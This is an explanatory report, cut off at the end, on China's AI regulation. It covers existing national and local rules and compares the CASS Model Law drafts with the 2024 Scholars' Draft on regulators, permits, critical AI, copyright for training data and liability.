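- **Recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022.** Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the regulator and carry out security assessments. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they may not use data on people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.
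- **Deep synthesis, in force from January 2023.** Providers of synthetic text, images, sound and video must verify users' identities, manage content and mark synthetic material. The filing duty also extends to some companies that only supply the technology.
- **Generative AI, issued in 2023.** Companies that offer these services to the public in China must use lawful training data, prevent illegal or discriminatory output and handle complaints. Some must also file with the regulator and pass a security assessment before launch.
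- **Content labelling, in force from September 2025.** AI-generated material must carry labels that people can see and hidden identifiers in its metadata. Platforms that distribute it must check for the identifiers.

Algorithm filing has become routine. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite a count of 2,579 registered algorithms by August 2024, including 1,919 for deep synthesis and 188 for generative AI.

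Two more sets of rules took effect in 2026. Since March, internal committees at organisations working on AI have had to review the ethics of most projects. Outside experts may also have to review riskier work, such as highly autonomous systems in safety-critical settings. Since July, providers of AI companions, which imitate human personalities or offer lasting emotional interaction, have had to make clear that users are dealing with AI, guard against emotional dependency and protect children.

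Enforcement increased too. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against AI services that had skipped filing, labelled content badly or spread false information. In June it opened a platform for public complaints.

Local legislatures started earlier, with Shenzhen and Shanghai passing regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022, before large language models were widely known in China. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the state news magazine Liaowang (瞭望), explains that both cities require advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk uses. For lower-risk uses, they rely on disclosure beforehand and control afterwards. Shenzhen's regulation also requires the government to publish lists of possible uses for AI. Inspectors from the city's legislature later found that officials had sometimes been better at publishing the lists than at putting the uses into practice.

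Many more places followed in 2026, including Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen. By October, all five legislatures had begun reviewing bills. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found that local AI regulations mostly repeated existing rules, but some of the new bills go further. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain certain algorithmic decisions on request in fields such as health care and finance. Hangzhou's draft would require officials to guard against employers using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs.

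The national legislature first added AI to the Cybersecurity Law through a 2025 amendment. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission, presented the change as a response to new challenges from AI online, according to China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025). The provision supports basic research and AI infrastructure and calls for stronger ethical standards and safety regulation, as An reported in *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*. It became Article 20 of the law. Legal 500 notes that it creates no detailed duties for companies but gives later AI rules a basis in statute.

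The State Council's revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law goes into more detail. It had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and contains 170 articles and a new chapter on autonomous vehicles (Yang, 2026, *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles*). The chapter sets conditions for using public roads and covers insurance. If a vehicle breaks traffic rules while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer must deal with the violation, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) describes this as making those companies legally responsible.

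Drivers who use assistance systems remain fully responsible for safe driving, under guiding cases covered in Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). For more automated vehicles, regulators have issued a mandatory safety standard that should take effect in July 2027, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026).

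Even this narrower kind of legislation was slow. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) reports that government agencies sought comments on changes to the traffic law in 2015 and again in 2021, and the 2021 draft already had a provision on automated driving. The bill reached the legislature five years later, so a three-year gap after the AI law's first listing is not especially long by comparison.

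### What the existing rules leave out

The largest gap is liability outside driving. The traffic bill assigns responsibility for a self-driving car's violations, but no comparable statute divides responsibility when a chatbot gives harmful advice or an AI agent makes a costly mistake. The experts and local lawmakers whom 瞭望 interviewed wanted national law to state that AI has no legal personality and that humans bear responsibility, and then to separate the duties of those who provide, deploy and use a system.

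The law on training data is nearly as unsettled. Zhi said the shortage of law was greatest, and held back the industry most, in data ownership, trading and profit sharing. Companies must already use lawful data to train public services, but it is not always clear what the law allows. Courts in Beijing, Suzhou and Shanghai have also reached different results on copyright in AI output, depending on how much a person contributed.

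The CAC's rules also apply mainly to online services. In the 2024 forum, Han attributed this to the agency's limited remit and argued that a general law should also cover products such as surgical robots and self-driving cars. The generative AI rules don't apply to research and development that stays closed to the public, so a company can build a powerful model for internal use without having to follow them. The 2026 ethics rules cover some of this work, but mostly through the company's own review committee.

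Finally, departmental rules still set most of the detailed duties. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no State Council regulation specifically about AI, and Legal 500's later survey lists none. AI services operate across the country, but local regulations apply only within their own territory. The people 瞭望 interviewed therefore wanted national legislation on citizens' rights and cross-regional governance, though they welcomed the local experiments.

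## What does the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law propose?

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published its own full draft of an AI law in August 2023, two months after the State Council first listed such a law. The CASS Model Law would set up a national AI office and require a permit for any AI on a "negative list", a government list of sensitive products and services. Other providers could file details with the regulator after launching. Later versions kept this system but exempted small services from filing and gave open-source developers much more help.

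Zhou Hui, deputy director of CASS's research office on internet and information law, led the team, which wrote the draft as part of a CASS research project on how China reviews AI ethics and regulates AI. The text has no official standing. According to Graham Webster, who introduced a DigiChina forum on the draft that month, the drafters offered it as a reference for legislators and already expected to write a version 2.0.

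Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023, version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 and version 3.0 on 29 March 2025. The drafting group grew over these versions. Experts from 20 academies and universities and one company wrote version 2.0, and some of them advised the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Version 3.0 has 30 named authors and still appears to be the latest.

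### What version 1.0 covers

The first version, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), has 73 articles in seven chapters. It begins with general principles and state support for AI, then sets out the permit system, companies' duties, the regulator's powers and legal liability. The last chapter defines terms and leaves the date of entry into force blank.

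Article 71 defines AI as automated systems that have some autonomy, serve particular goals and affect the physical or virtual world, for example by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition includes devices that contain such systems, so it would cover surgical robots and other products that mostly fall outside the internet regulator's current rules.

The same article divides people and companies into three roles. Developers design algorithms, label data, and train and test models. Providers offer AI commercially or to the public, or supply technical support for such services, and users are those who use AI. But the definition of a developer covers those who "only" do research and development. Under a literal reading, a company that trains a model and also sells access to it would be a provider and not a developer, and would be exempt from the duties that apply only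 to developers. The drafters probably didn't intend this.

The law would also apply to activities abroad that affect China's national security, public interests or the rights of its people and organisations (Article 2). Foreign developers and providers covered by the law would need an office or representative in China (Article 41). Article 14 repeats familiar Chinese rules on content. AI must follow "socialist core values" and may not generate, for example, material that incites people to overthrow the state.

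### One national AI office

Under Article 12, a National AI Office would be in charge of developing and managing AI, and provinces and major cities would have their own AI authorities. The national office would write rules, organise standard-setting, monitor and audit AI technology, run warning and emergency systems, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). If it found a serious risk, it could summon the company involved and require it to fix the problem, explain its conduct or hire an outside auditor (Article 54). The draft has no rule for cases where the office's role in promoting the industry conflicts with its role in policing it.

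The drafters wanted a single office to solve the "nine dragons" problem of overlapping supervision. Mingli Shi, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubted that a new office would be enough. China's Personal Information Protection Law had put the Cyberspace Administration in charge of coordinating privacy regulation, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police and sector regulators still had a share of the work. Shi argued that an AI office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that existing agencies would have to accept limits on their own powers.

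Version 1.0 largely meets Shi's first condition, since Articles 51, 54 and 61 give the office all three kinds of power. It doesn't meet the second, because Article 12 directs other departments to cooperate "based on their respective responsibilities", which leaves those responsibilities unchanged.

Existing agencies already deal with competition, privacy and the industries that use AI. Another contributor, Qiheng Chen, wrote that before legislators could define a new regulator's authority, they would have to identify harms from AI that existing laws and regulations can't address.

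The drafters kept the single regulator in version 2.0. In the 2024 journal forum, Zhou Hui said the new version described the regulator's duties more systematically and added a committee of experts on AI ethics. The regulator would set up this committee to study ethical problems and guide ethics reviews. Avoiding duplicate supervision is a reason to prefer one AI regulator to several, but it doesn't answer Chen's question, and Zhou did not name any powers that other agencies should give up.

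### How the negative list works

The national office would lead the drafting of the negative list and update it regularly. Article 23 sets two tests for the list. The first is how important the AI is to the economy and society. The second is how much national security, the public interest, the economic order or people's rights would suffer if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used the AI.

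These tests suit a system that runs a power grid or a model that criminals could misuse. They fit less well when AI causes harm without an attacker, as when a medical system makes bad diagnoses in normal use. The office might still list such a system because of its importance, but the second test doesn't clearly cover it.

The office would have to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73). After that, anyone wanting to develop or provide something on the list would need a permit first (Article 24). To obtain one, an applicant would have to meet these main conditions under Article 25:

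- It is a legal entity established in China, and the person in charge is a Chinese citizen.
- It has expert staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and legal compliance.
- It has working systems for quality management, data security and ethics review.
- It has technical safeguards, and emergency procedures that match the risks.
- It has suitable premises, equipment and funding.

A foreign company therefore could not apply directly, but a Chinese subsidiary with a Chinese head could. The applicant would also submit a security assessment and summaries of its technical records (Article 26). The office would check the paperwork within 10 working days and decide within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible 10-day extension. It would have to give written reasons for any refusal (Article 27).

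The procedure is quick as written but awkward for research. A developer would need the permit before starting work, and it is unclear how anyone could assess the security of a system that doesn't exist yet. Companies would also need a new permit whenever technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users changed the risks (Article 29). Developers update large models often, and the article doesn't specify how big a change in risk would require a new permit.

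Providers of AI outside the list would face a much lighter procedure. Within 10 working days of launching, they would file their details, the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). If the documents were complete, the regulator would have 30 working days to issue a filing number (Article 45).

Two of the DigiChina contributors thought the system's effect would depend on what went on the list. Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the AI safety organisation that arranged the translation, pointed out that the draft didn't explain how the list would relate to the science ministry's existing ethics reviews. Johanna Costigan was more positive because a list would make clear what companies could do freely, and quoted Wang Jun, one of the drafters, as saying that "clear and specified obligations can significantly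 improve the business environment". Costigan described the listed items as off-limits, but companies could offer them with a permit. Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird noted that the draft has no list of banned uses.

The practical change in version 2.0 was to narrow the filing duty, so that providers with fewer users than a set threshold would not have to file. Version 1.0 already had separate procedures for permits and registration, although Akin Gump describes their clear separation as a feature of version 2.0.

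| Activity | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or providing AI on the list | Permit in advance | Permit in advance |
| Providing AI outside the list, above the user threshold | File after launch | File |
| Providing AI outside the list, below the user threshold | File after launch | No filing |
| Only developing AI outside the list | No filing | No filing |

Zhou Hui argued in the journal forum that because AI changes quickly and has great potential, a scheme with many poorly defined risk levels would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. A list with one clear boundary was meant to avoid that. The threshold, for which Zhou gave no figure, would relieve small firms, but it doesn't resolve Shi's objection because the regulator would still decide how long and how precise the list is.

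### Duties of developers and providers

Version 1.0 sets general duties for both developers and providers. Both must test AI for security before release (Article 33) and run a risk management system (Article 38). Article 37 also requires developers to prevent harmful bias when they prepare training data and design models, and providers to do so when they manage the finished service's inputs and outputs.

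Most duties towards the public fall on providers. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and label synthetic content (Article 35). A user can demand an explanation of how a product makes decisions if it greatly affects their rights or interests (Article 36). Providers must also audit their services at least every two years (Article 46) and keep automatic logs (Article 47). When they close a service, they must give 30 working days' notice and then delete users' personal information (Article 48).

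Article 34 sets out how developers and providers must work together on security incidents. A developer that learns of an incident must act at once and tell the provider, which must deal with the problem, inform users and report to the authorities. If a provider reports an incident, the developer must check whether its own work is the cause. If so, the developer must warn every other provider and suspend the product until the problem is solved. A provider may skip the notice to users if its measures effectively prevent real harm, but the national office can overrule that decision.

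Chen considered this division of labour a major improvement on China's generative AI rules, which treat everyone from the model's maker to the final seller as a "service provider". Providers would still carry most of the duties, but developers would have to help them explain algorithms and assess risks, and could not refuse by citing contracts or trade secrets.

Developers of AI on the negative list must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess safety during development (Article 42). Providers of such AI have similar duties and must make sure that people can intervene or take over at any time while the system runs by itself (Article 50).

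That last requirement is the draft's most concrete rule on human control. Article 4 contains a broader principle, applying to everyone, that humans should always be able to supervise and control AI. But the general penalty clause doesn't cover Article 4, so the principle alone would give the regulator little to enforce. Outside the negative list, human control would depend mostly on the general duties of safety and risk management.

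### Extra rules for foundation models

Article 43 sets special rules for developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt for many purposes. The rules apply whether or not the model is on the negative list. The developer must manage risks to national security and the public, keep proper systems for managing its models and data, and set fair terms of use for companies that build on the model. If one of those companies seriously breaks the law, the developer must take measures such as cutting off service to that company.

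The developer must also set up an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise how it develops the model, and must publish a social responsibility report every year. Jason Zhou saw these rules and those on human control as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts' concerns about advanced AI were partly converging.

The draft doesn't define a foundation model or set a threshold of size or capability, so a small university model might face the same duties as a leading company's. It also doesn't give the independent body any power to see internal documents, delay a release or report to the regulator, so a company could set up a weak body and still comply.

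### Overlap with data law

Many of these duties resemble ones companies already have under China's data protection law. Dorwart thought firms could add some of them to existing routines, including impact assessments, record-keeping, security measures and transparency notices.

Other parts would be harder to reconcile. The Personal Information Protection Law has its own categories, such as a company that processes data on another's behalf, which don't match the draft's categories of developer and provider. Two companies might therefore have to work out their liability under both systems in the same contract. Dorwart also expected trouble from overlapping filings and security assessments. The personal information law already had provisions on automated decisions that harm individuals, but Dorwart knew of no case of the authorities enforcing them.

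Version 1.0 does little to prevent duplicate procedures. Articles 39 and 40 would require companies to carry out security assessments and ethics reviews "in accordance with relevant national regulations", so the existing procedures would continue alongside the new ones.

The drafters later addressed part of the problem in version 2.0. They proposed reducing companies' duties to protect personal information while they develop foundation models, and writing specific rules on using this information for training. Zhou Hui presented these changes as ways to support innovation and secure a supply of data, not as a reply to Dorwart. The changes would ease one of the conflicts between AI development and data law, but would also weaken privacy protection somewhat. Zhou's account of version 2.0 does not mention combining the overlapping assessments.

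### State support, penalties and exemptions

Chapter 2 is about promoting AI. The state would provide public computing power (Article 16), build databases and open more public data for AI (Article 18), and encourage local investment funds to support the industry (Article 21). Government agencies and state-owned companies would try out AI early and give priority to buying safe and reliable products (Article 22). Most of these articles use words such as "support" and "encourage" and set no budgets or deadlines, so companies could hardly enforce them in court. The duties in later chapters are far more specific.

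Penalties under Article 61 begin with orders to correct the problem, warnings and confiscation of illegal gains. A company that refuses to correct a violation could be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the maximum rises to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the managers responsible could be fined up to 1 million yuan. Operating without a required permit could bring a fine of up to 4% of revenue (Article 63). A provider that gets its filing number by submitting false information could be fined at most 100,000 yuan.

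The penalty articles contain some drafting errors. Article 63 refers to Article 32 for the permit requirement, but the requirement is in Article 24. The general penalties cover Articles 34 to 51, a range that leaves out the duty to test AI before release and includes the list of the regulator's own tasks. The incorrect article numbers probably come from an earlier draft, and anyone using version 1.0 as a model would need to fix them.

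Under Article 66, a developer or provider would be liable if it failed to fulfil its duties under the law and its AI harmed someone's rights, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps victims, who usually can't see inside its system. Article 67 would also let prosecutors and consumer organisations sue on behalf of large groups.

Several exemptions would soften these rules. The national office would list minor violations that bring no fine (Article 55) and run a regulatory "sandbox", a trial scheme in which companies face reduced duties or liability (Article 56). Article 69 goes furthest, requiring the authorities to treat a company's offence as minor and not punish it if the company's internal compliance system passes an evaluation. The article has no exception for serious harm, so a company that passes might avoid even the 4% fine. For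 crimes, prosecutors could choose whether to be lenient.

Article 59 of the draft would also let the national office restrict or ban AI activities in China by foreign organisations that harm the country's security or its citizens' rights. Article 60 would let China retaliate against countries that discriminate against it in AI research, investment or trade.

### Open source and copyright in later versions

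Version 1.1 came only a few weeks after version 1.0. Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) describes it as dealing with safety and the division of responsibilities at a time of rapid AI development. Both subjects were already central to version 1.0. The next two versions made bigger changes, many of which concerned open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify.

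Chen had criticised version 1.0 for treating open-source models the same as other models. Researchers who share a model may lack the money to meet ongoing legal duties. Chen also argued that open models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies, which usually keep their best models private.

The drafters made open source a main theme of version 2.0. They proposed support for open-source platforms, communities and foundations, special compliance guidance, and government purchases of open-source products that meet national standards. People who provide free, open-source AI could have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions. This answers most of Chen's criticism, although much depends on those conditions, which Zhou Hui did not describe. In Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), the economist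 Liu Gang also welcomed clearer legal boundaries for AI businesses.

The copyright provisions changed just as much. Version 1.0 only encouraged the state to explore intellectual property rules suited to AI (Article 10). To secure enough training data, the drafters called in version 2.0 for both fair use, which allows some uses of a work without permission or payment, and statutory licensing, which usually requires payment but not permission. They also wanted rules on who can protect AI output and when that output infringes someone else's rights.

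Version 3.0 is more specific. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, its Article 21 would let developers train open-source models on copyrighted material from the internet unless the creators opt out. Version 3.0 also defines open-source AI. Without a strict definition, a company could release a small part of a model and claim the open-source exemption for all of it.

An opt-out rule favours developers because most creators will never use it, and some won't know anyone has copied their work. Limiting the rule to open-source models gives the public something in return, since others can use the resulting model. But companies with closed models would need another legal basis for much of their training data.

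Article 81 of version 3.0 adds a "safe harbour", a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported that it would apply when generative AI services infringe other people's rights. Zhou, Cao and colleagues, who drafted the law, present the rule in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* as a way to balance innovation and accountability where it is hard to tell what or who caused the harm. It departs somewhat from version 1.0, which required a provider that had failed in its duties to prove that it was not at fault.

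### Other additions in versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 also proposed AI "special zones", cities with more freedom to set their own AI rules as long as they respect national law. Developers and providers could claim tax credits for spending on safety. State agencies and platform operators would have extra duties when they provide or use AI, because of their particular power over the people they serve. The summary published with *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) expresses hope that the draft will also contribute to international debate. Its drafters had it translated into other languages.

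When version 3.0 came out at a legal forum in March 2025, Legal Daily singled out two new ideas. One was to build ethics into every stage of a system's life, whereas version 1.0 had mostly referred companies to existing ethics reviews. The other was a regular check on whether policies still suited the technology, which Zhou and colleagues describe as an assessment of both new and existing laws. This could help with the duplication that Dorwart had criticised, if assessors looked for overlaps as well as outdated rules.

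Version 3.0 also protects whistleblowers, which could make the rest of the law easier to enforce because regulators can't easily see what happens inside an AI company. Version 1.0 gave people a right to complain but didn't protect them from their employer if they did. Other additions include rights for users, measures for AI in medicine and finance, and tax incentives and outside evaluation services to help smaller companies.

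## What does the Scholars' Draft of 2024 propose?

A second group of Chinese legal scholars published its own complete draft AI law, the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024, seven months after the first CASS Model Law. It would let companies develop and launch most AI without a new permit. The heaviest duties would apply only to "critical AI", such as systems that run important infrastructure or greatly affect people's lives, and mostly after the government had identified a system as critical. Under certain conditions, developers could train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment. People could claim compensation more easily for harm caused by critical AI than for harm caused by other AI.

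### Who wrote it

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, led the group. Zhang was one of two Chinese members of the United Nations' advisory body on AI and, according to Geopolitechs, has contributed actively to China's consultations on AI rules. The other six drafters came from five other universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where Cheng Ying works. Most of them explained their choices two months later in the 2024 journal forum.

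MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) reported that the group wrote the draft at the government's prompting. Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024) described it as a text for the legislature to consider. The draft is an academic proposal without legal effect, and Legal 500 still lists it as one. The March 2024 text appears to be the only public version, while the CASS team's draft has reached version 3.0.

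*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 96 articles in nine chapters, which cover general principles, state support for AI, users' rights, the duties of developers and providers, supervision, special uses, international cooperation, legal liability, and definitions. Its Chinese subtitle (学者建议稿) means a draft that scholars suggest. The English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) renders this as "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars", which sounds like an official bill out for comment.

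### What the law would cover

Article 94 defines AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour for purposes such as prediction, recommendation, decision-making and content generation. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, wanted this narrower kind of definition, but plenty of ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations.

Developers, providers and users are the people and organisations that develop, provide or use AI products and services. A company that trains a model and sells access to it would be both a developer and a provider. A hospital or employer that applies AI to other people would be a user, as would someone who asks a chatbot a question.

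Some of the rights in the Scholars' Draft also belong to people who do not use the AI system. Under Article 35, anyone whose interests AI may significantly affect could ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have it made again with human involvement. Under Article 37, employers could not discipline or dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI.

Article 95 excludes private and family use, scientific research, free and open-source AI, and military AI, for which the Central Military Commission would write separate rules. In the journal forum, Han argued that covering pure research would force many university laboratories to assess risks and check data quality as companies do. The law would cover development only if it led to a product or service for others. Han excluded free open-source releases because the people who publish a model can't effectively control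 what others do with it.

The open-source exclusion would let a company give away a very powerful model without taking on any of the duties for critical AI, however many people used it. Han meant to exempt only the act of giving the model away, but Article 95 excludes "free and open-source AI" without defining the term. On a literal reading, a business that built a free service on such a model might also claim the exemption. Article 90 is more consistent with Han's narrower exemption, because it makes companies that build on a foundation model responsible for what they build.

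### What counts as critical AI

Article 50 names four types:

- AI in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom, dignity or other personal rights
- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify.

The government would identify critical AI and publish the results (Article 62). After receiving notice, a provider would have seven working days to register on a national platform (Article 53). From that point, the developer and provider would need a safety department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan. They would have to assess the system's risks at least once a year, report the results to the regulator, and warn users about any dangers they found. Regulators could make random inspections and order outside audits.

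Wang and colleagues describe this as a notification system in place of the CASS team's negative list. Companies could start work without approval and take on the extra duties only after designation. But Article 49 would keep any permit requirements in other laws or regulations.

Zhang defended the category mainly as a way to reduce the burden on everyone else. Cheng added that Chinese companies were still catching up with foreign rivals and that uniform regulation could slow them further. Cheng cited the American executive order on AI then in force, which required disclosure only from developers of models more capable than GPT-4.

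Designation can come too late, because a dangerous system could be in wide use before regulators notice it. Article 42 partly addresses this by requiring a risk assessment before any AI product or service launches, critical or not. The assessment would have to cover bias, effects on the public and individuals, ethics review and the quality of safeguards. Companies would have to keep it for at least three years but would not have to submit it, so people outside the company might never read it.

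The criteria are also hard to apply. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called them vague and pointed out that the draft gives no number for the foundation model threshold. It is also unclear whether a model must be large by all three measures or only one. Zhou Hui's objection to poorly defined risk levels applies to Article 50.

Zhang answered that regulators should adjust the categories as the technology changes, which would avoid treating very different systems alike. That is a good reason to let regulators set the figures, but until they published them, many companies would not know how the law would apply to them.

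Article 61 grades all AI by its importance and the harm it could cause, but it is not clear how these grades would relate to the four critical types. Companies without critical AI would also have to report major incidents, keep logs, act against illegal use and put hidden identifiers in AI content. Cheng understated these duties in telling Global Times that the draft regulates only critical AI, whereas the EU has four risk levels.

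### Courts, medicine, driving and general AI

Chapter VI has one article for each of nine uses or types of AI. Government officials, judges and doctors could use AI decisions only as a reference. People dealing with a court's AI could stop using it at any time, and medical AI would require the appropriate licences.

Self-driving cars would need permits for road tests, sale and transport services. Their makers would be barred from programming them to discriminate unreasonably between other road users in an emergency (Article 75). The article does not specify who pays after a crash. Other articles would require news organisations to review AI-written news before release, and would ban the use of social media bots to manipulate product reviews.

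Zheng Zhifeng said in the forum that this chapter was meant to settle the typical problem of each use in general terms and guide more detailed laws later. Cheng, another drafter, thought instead that separate industry laws should handle road testing and liability for medical AI, because a general law should be "coarse rather than fine" (宜粗不宜细).

The drafters seem to have differed over bans too. Yang Jianjun wrote that the law should forbid emotion detection at work and in schools, and certain judgements about people based on their faces or fingerprints. The draft has no such bans. Under Article 74, those who process biometric data would need a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and should choose a non-biometric method if one works equally well. An employer could argue that emotion detection meets these conditions.

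The last article in the chapter concerns "general AI" (通用人工智能), a term often translated as artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive abilities that people can apply in many fields. AI Safety in China noted that, unlike many Western definitions, this one does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence. Large language models available in 2024 could arguably qualify.

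Developers of general AI would have to make it safe through "value alignment" (training it to act in line with human values) and other technical methods. They would also have to assess it regularly and report the results to the regulator (Article 77). This is stricter than the ordinary duties, since other developers would not have to report their assessments. But the article sets no standard for adequate alignment and does not require developers to delay or stop a release after a bad result.

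### Supervision and pilots

The Scholars' Draft would have existing ministries each supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59), under a national coordination mechanism that would guide strategy and write common rules (Article 58). It does not propose a new national AI office. Inspectors could enter premises, copy records and, with approval, seize equipment.

This would be easier to set up than a new agency, and hospitals and carmakers would deal with regulators who know their industries. It suits general-purpose models less well. Cheng cited a British government white paper on how such models span too many fields to fall under any single regulator. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) found that China's agencies often pursued conflicting agendas, and Article 58 does not specify who would settle their disagreements.

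Under Article 66, companies could join supervised pilots, similar to the "sandbox" in the CASS draft. Regulators would offer participants easier entry, help with assessments and audits, or relief from liability. The draft leaves the length and conditions of these pilots to later rules. It also doesn't specify whether relief from liability could reduce what a company owes to someone it injures during a pilot, or only what it owes to the state.

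### Training data and copyright

In 2024, McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024), in *Regulating AI in China*, found no reported Chinese case on whether developers may train AI on copyrighted material without a licence. Article 24 of the draft would permit it on three conditions:

- The developer uses the data for a different purpose or function from the original one.
- This does not affect the normal use of the data.
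- It does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests.

A developer that met all three would need no permission and pay nothing, but would have to mark the source conspicuously.

For example, people buy novels to read them, while a developer uses the text to teach a model patterns of language, so training on a novel would probably meet the first condition. The other two conditions depend more on what the model can do afterwards. If it reproduced long passages, or wrote imitations that replaced the author's books, the author could plausibly claim unreasonable harm. If publishers were already selling licences for AI training, they could also argue that training was now a normal use of their books. CSET's introduction to the translation describes Article 24 as allowing training "in most cases", but that would depend on how courts applied these conditions.

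Cheng justified the rule by citing the shortage of good Chinese training data and more generous treatment abroad. Japan did not let copyright restrict training data, and American courts were leaning towards treating training as fair use.

Hu Kaizhong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argues that most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use and that copyright holders need stronger protection, according to MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate*. Hu was not discussing the draft, but the second and third conditions in its Article 24 closely follow tests already in China's Copyright Law. If Hu is right, much of that training might fail Article 24 as well.

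Article 24 gives copyright owners few practical tools. They could not opt out, and the article does not require the developer to have obtained its copies lawfully. The duty to mark sources at least recognises authors' contribution. But a model may learn from billions of documents, and the drafters did not explain where or how a developer should credit their authors. A public list of datasets would be feasible, though individual authors might not find their work in it.

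### Who owns what AI helps to make

Under Article 36, AI-generated content could receive copyright or patent protection if it met the usual legal requirements. Protection would depend on how much the user contributed to the final result. Only a person or a legal entity, such as a company, could own the rights. The provider and user could agree on who owns them, but without a clear agreement the rights would go to the user. Users seeking protection would have to disclose whether AI had generated most of the content.

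This is close to what some Chinese courts had already decided. McLellan and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The user had written dozens of lines of prompts and adjusted the image several times. In a 2018 case the same court refused to protect an article that software had generated automatically, because neither the developers nor the users had created it.

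Neither ruling binds other courts, so a statute would make the basic principle more certain. Hard cases would remain unsettled because Article 36 does not specify how much contribution is sufficient. The disclosure rule might also be difficult to enforce, because admitting that AI did most of the work could weaken a user's claim to protection.

### Who pays for harm

The draft's main liability rules depend on the type of AI and on who did something wrong:

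| Situation | Who pays | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI harms someone (Article 85) | Provider | It failed in a duty under the law |
| Critical AI harms someone (Article 85) | Provider | It cannot prove that it was not at fault |
| Someone uses AI wrongly or carelessly (Article 86) | User | The user was at fault; a developer or provider that failed in its duties also pays |
| A user infringes someone's rights through an AI service (Article 87) | User, sometimes with the provider | The provider knew or should have known, or did not act on a notice |
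| An AI product is defective (Article 88) | Producer and seller | The defect caused the harm |
| A company breaks the law with AI built on a foundation model (Article 90) | That company, sometimes with the model's provider | The model's provider knew or should have known and failed to act |

The main difference between ordinary and critical AI is who bears the burden of proof. With ordinary AI, victims would have to show that the provider had broken a duty, although the provider would hold most of the evidence. With critical AI, the provider would have to show that it had acted properly. Wang and colleagues say this burden falls on developers, but Article 85 names only providers.

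Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system misses a cancer. If the system counted as critical, its provider would be liable unless it could prove it was not at fault. The hospital could also be liable as a user if its doctors had simply accepted the result, because Article 72 allows AI only as a reference.

Some victims might receive no compensation. If an ordinary system caused harm even though its provider had fulfilled every duty and the user had been careful, neither would be liable under Articles 85 and 86. The victim could still sue over a defective product, but the draft leaves open whether an online service such as a chatbot is a product.

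Under the draft, a provider could avoid liability for a user's infringement by responding quickly to a notice from the rights holder. The notice would include initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider would have to forward it to the user and take steps such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If the provider failed to act in time, it would share liability only for the additional harm. A provider that already knew of the infringement, or should have known, would have to act without waiting for a notice.

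Article 90 protects the makers of foundation models. In the forum, Zhang argued that those who build on a model should bear legal responsibility, while the model's provider should owe reasonable care. Open-source models would be exempt from even this shared liability. This gives model makers more certainty, but it is hard to reconcile with Cheng's complaint that Chinese law already blames service providers for models they can hardly control. A small company that built a service on someone else's model would still be the first to be held liable.

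The draft would require a contract between the two companies on permitted uses, risks and liability. Large model-makers could probably write most of the contract's terms.

The Scholars' Draft would let victims claim punitive damages in serious cases where a company knew of a major safety risk and did nothing (Article 89). Prosecutors or consumer groups could sue on behalf of many people (Article 92). Regulators could separately fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover for serious violations.

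### AI insurance

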